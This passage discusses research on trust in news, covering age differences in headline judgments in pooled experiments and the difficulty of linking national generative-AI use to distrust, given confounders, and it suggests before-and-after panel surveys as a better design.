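People who say they trust the news more can still judge particular items more skeptically. Older Americans report more trust in the news, but in the pooled experiments that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development describes, they called more headlines false than younger people did. They were also better at telling true headlines from false ones. A general question about trust would have wrongly suggested that younger people were more suspicious. The experiments ended in 2023, so the age difference probably has little to do with generative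 AI.

Comparing countries is harder still. The longest series described here are American, so they can't show whether people in countries with more AI use are more distrustful. In Pfänder and Altay's data, Americans leaned towards suspicion about as much as people elsewhere, but those experiments came too early to test the effect of today's tools. Even a clear link between use and distrust would be weak evidence of cause, because countries where more people use generators may also differ in income, press freedom, political division and reliance on social media, any of which could affect trust. Surveying the same people before and after they start using a generator would remove many of these differences, and asking them to judge authentic pictures each time would make the comparison more useful.
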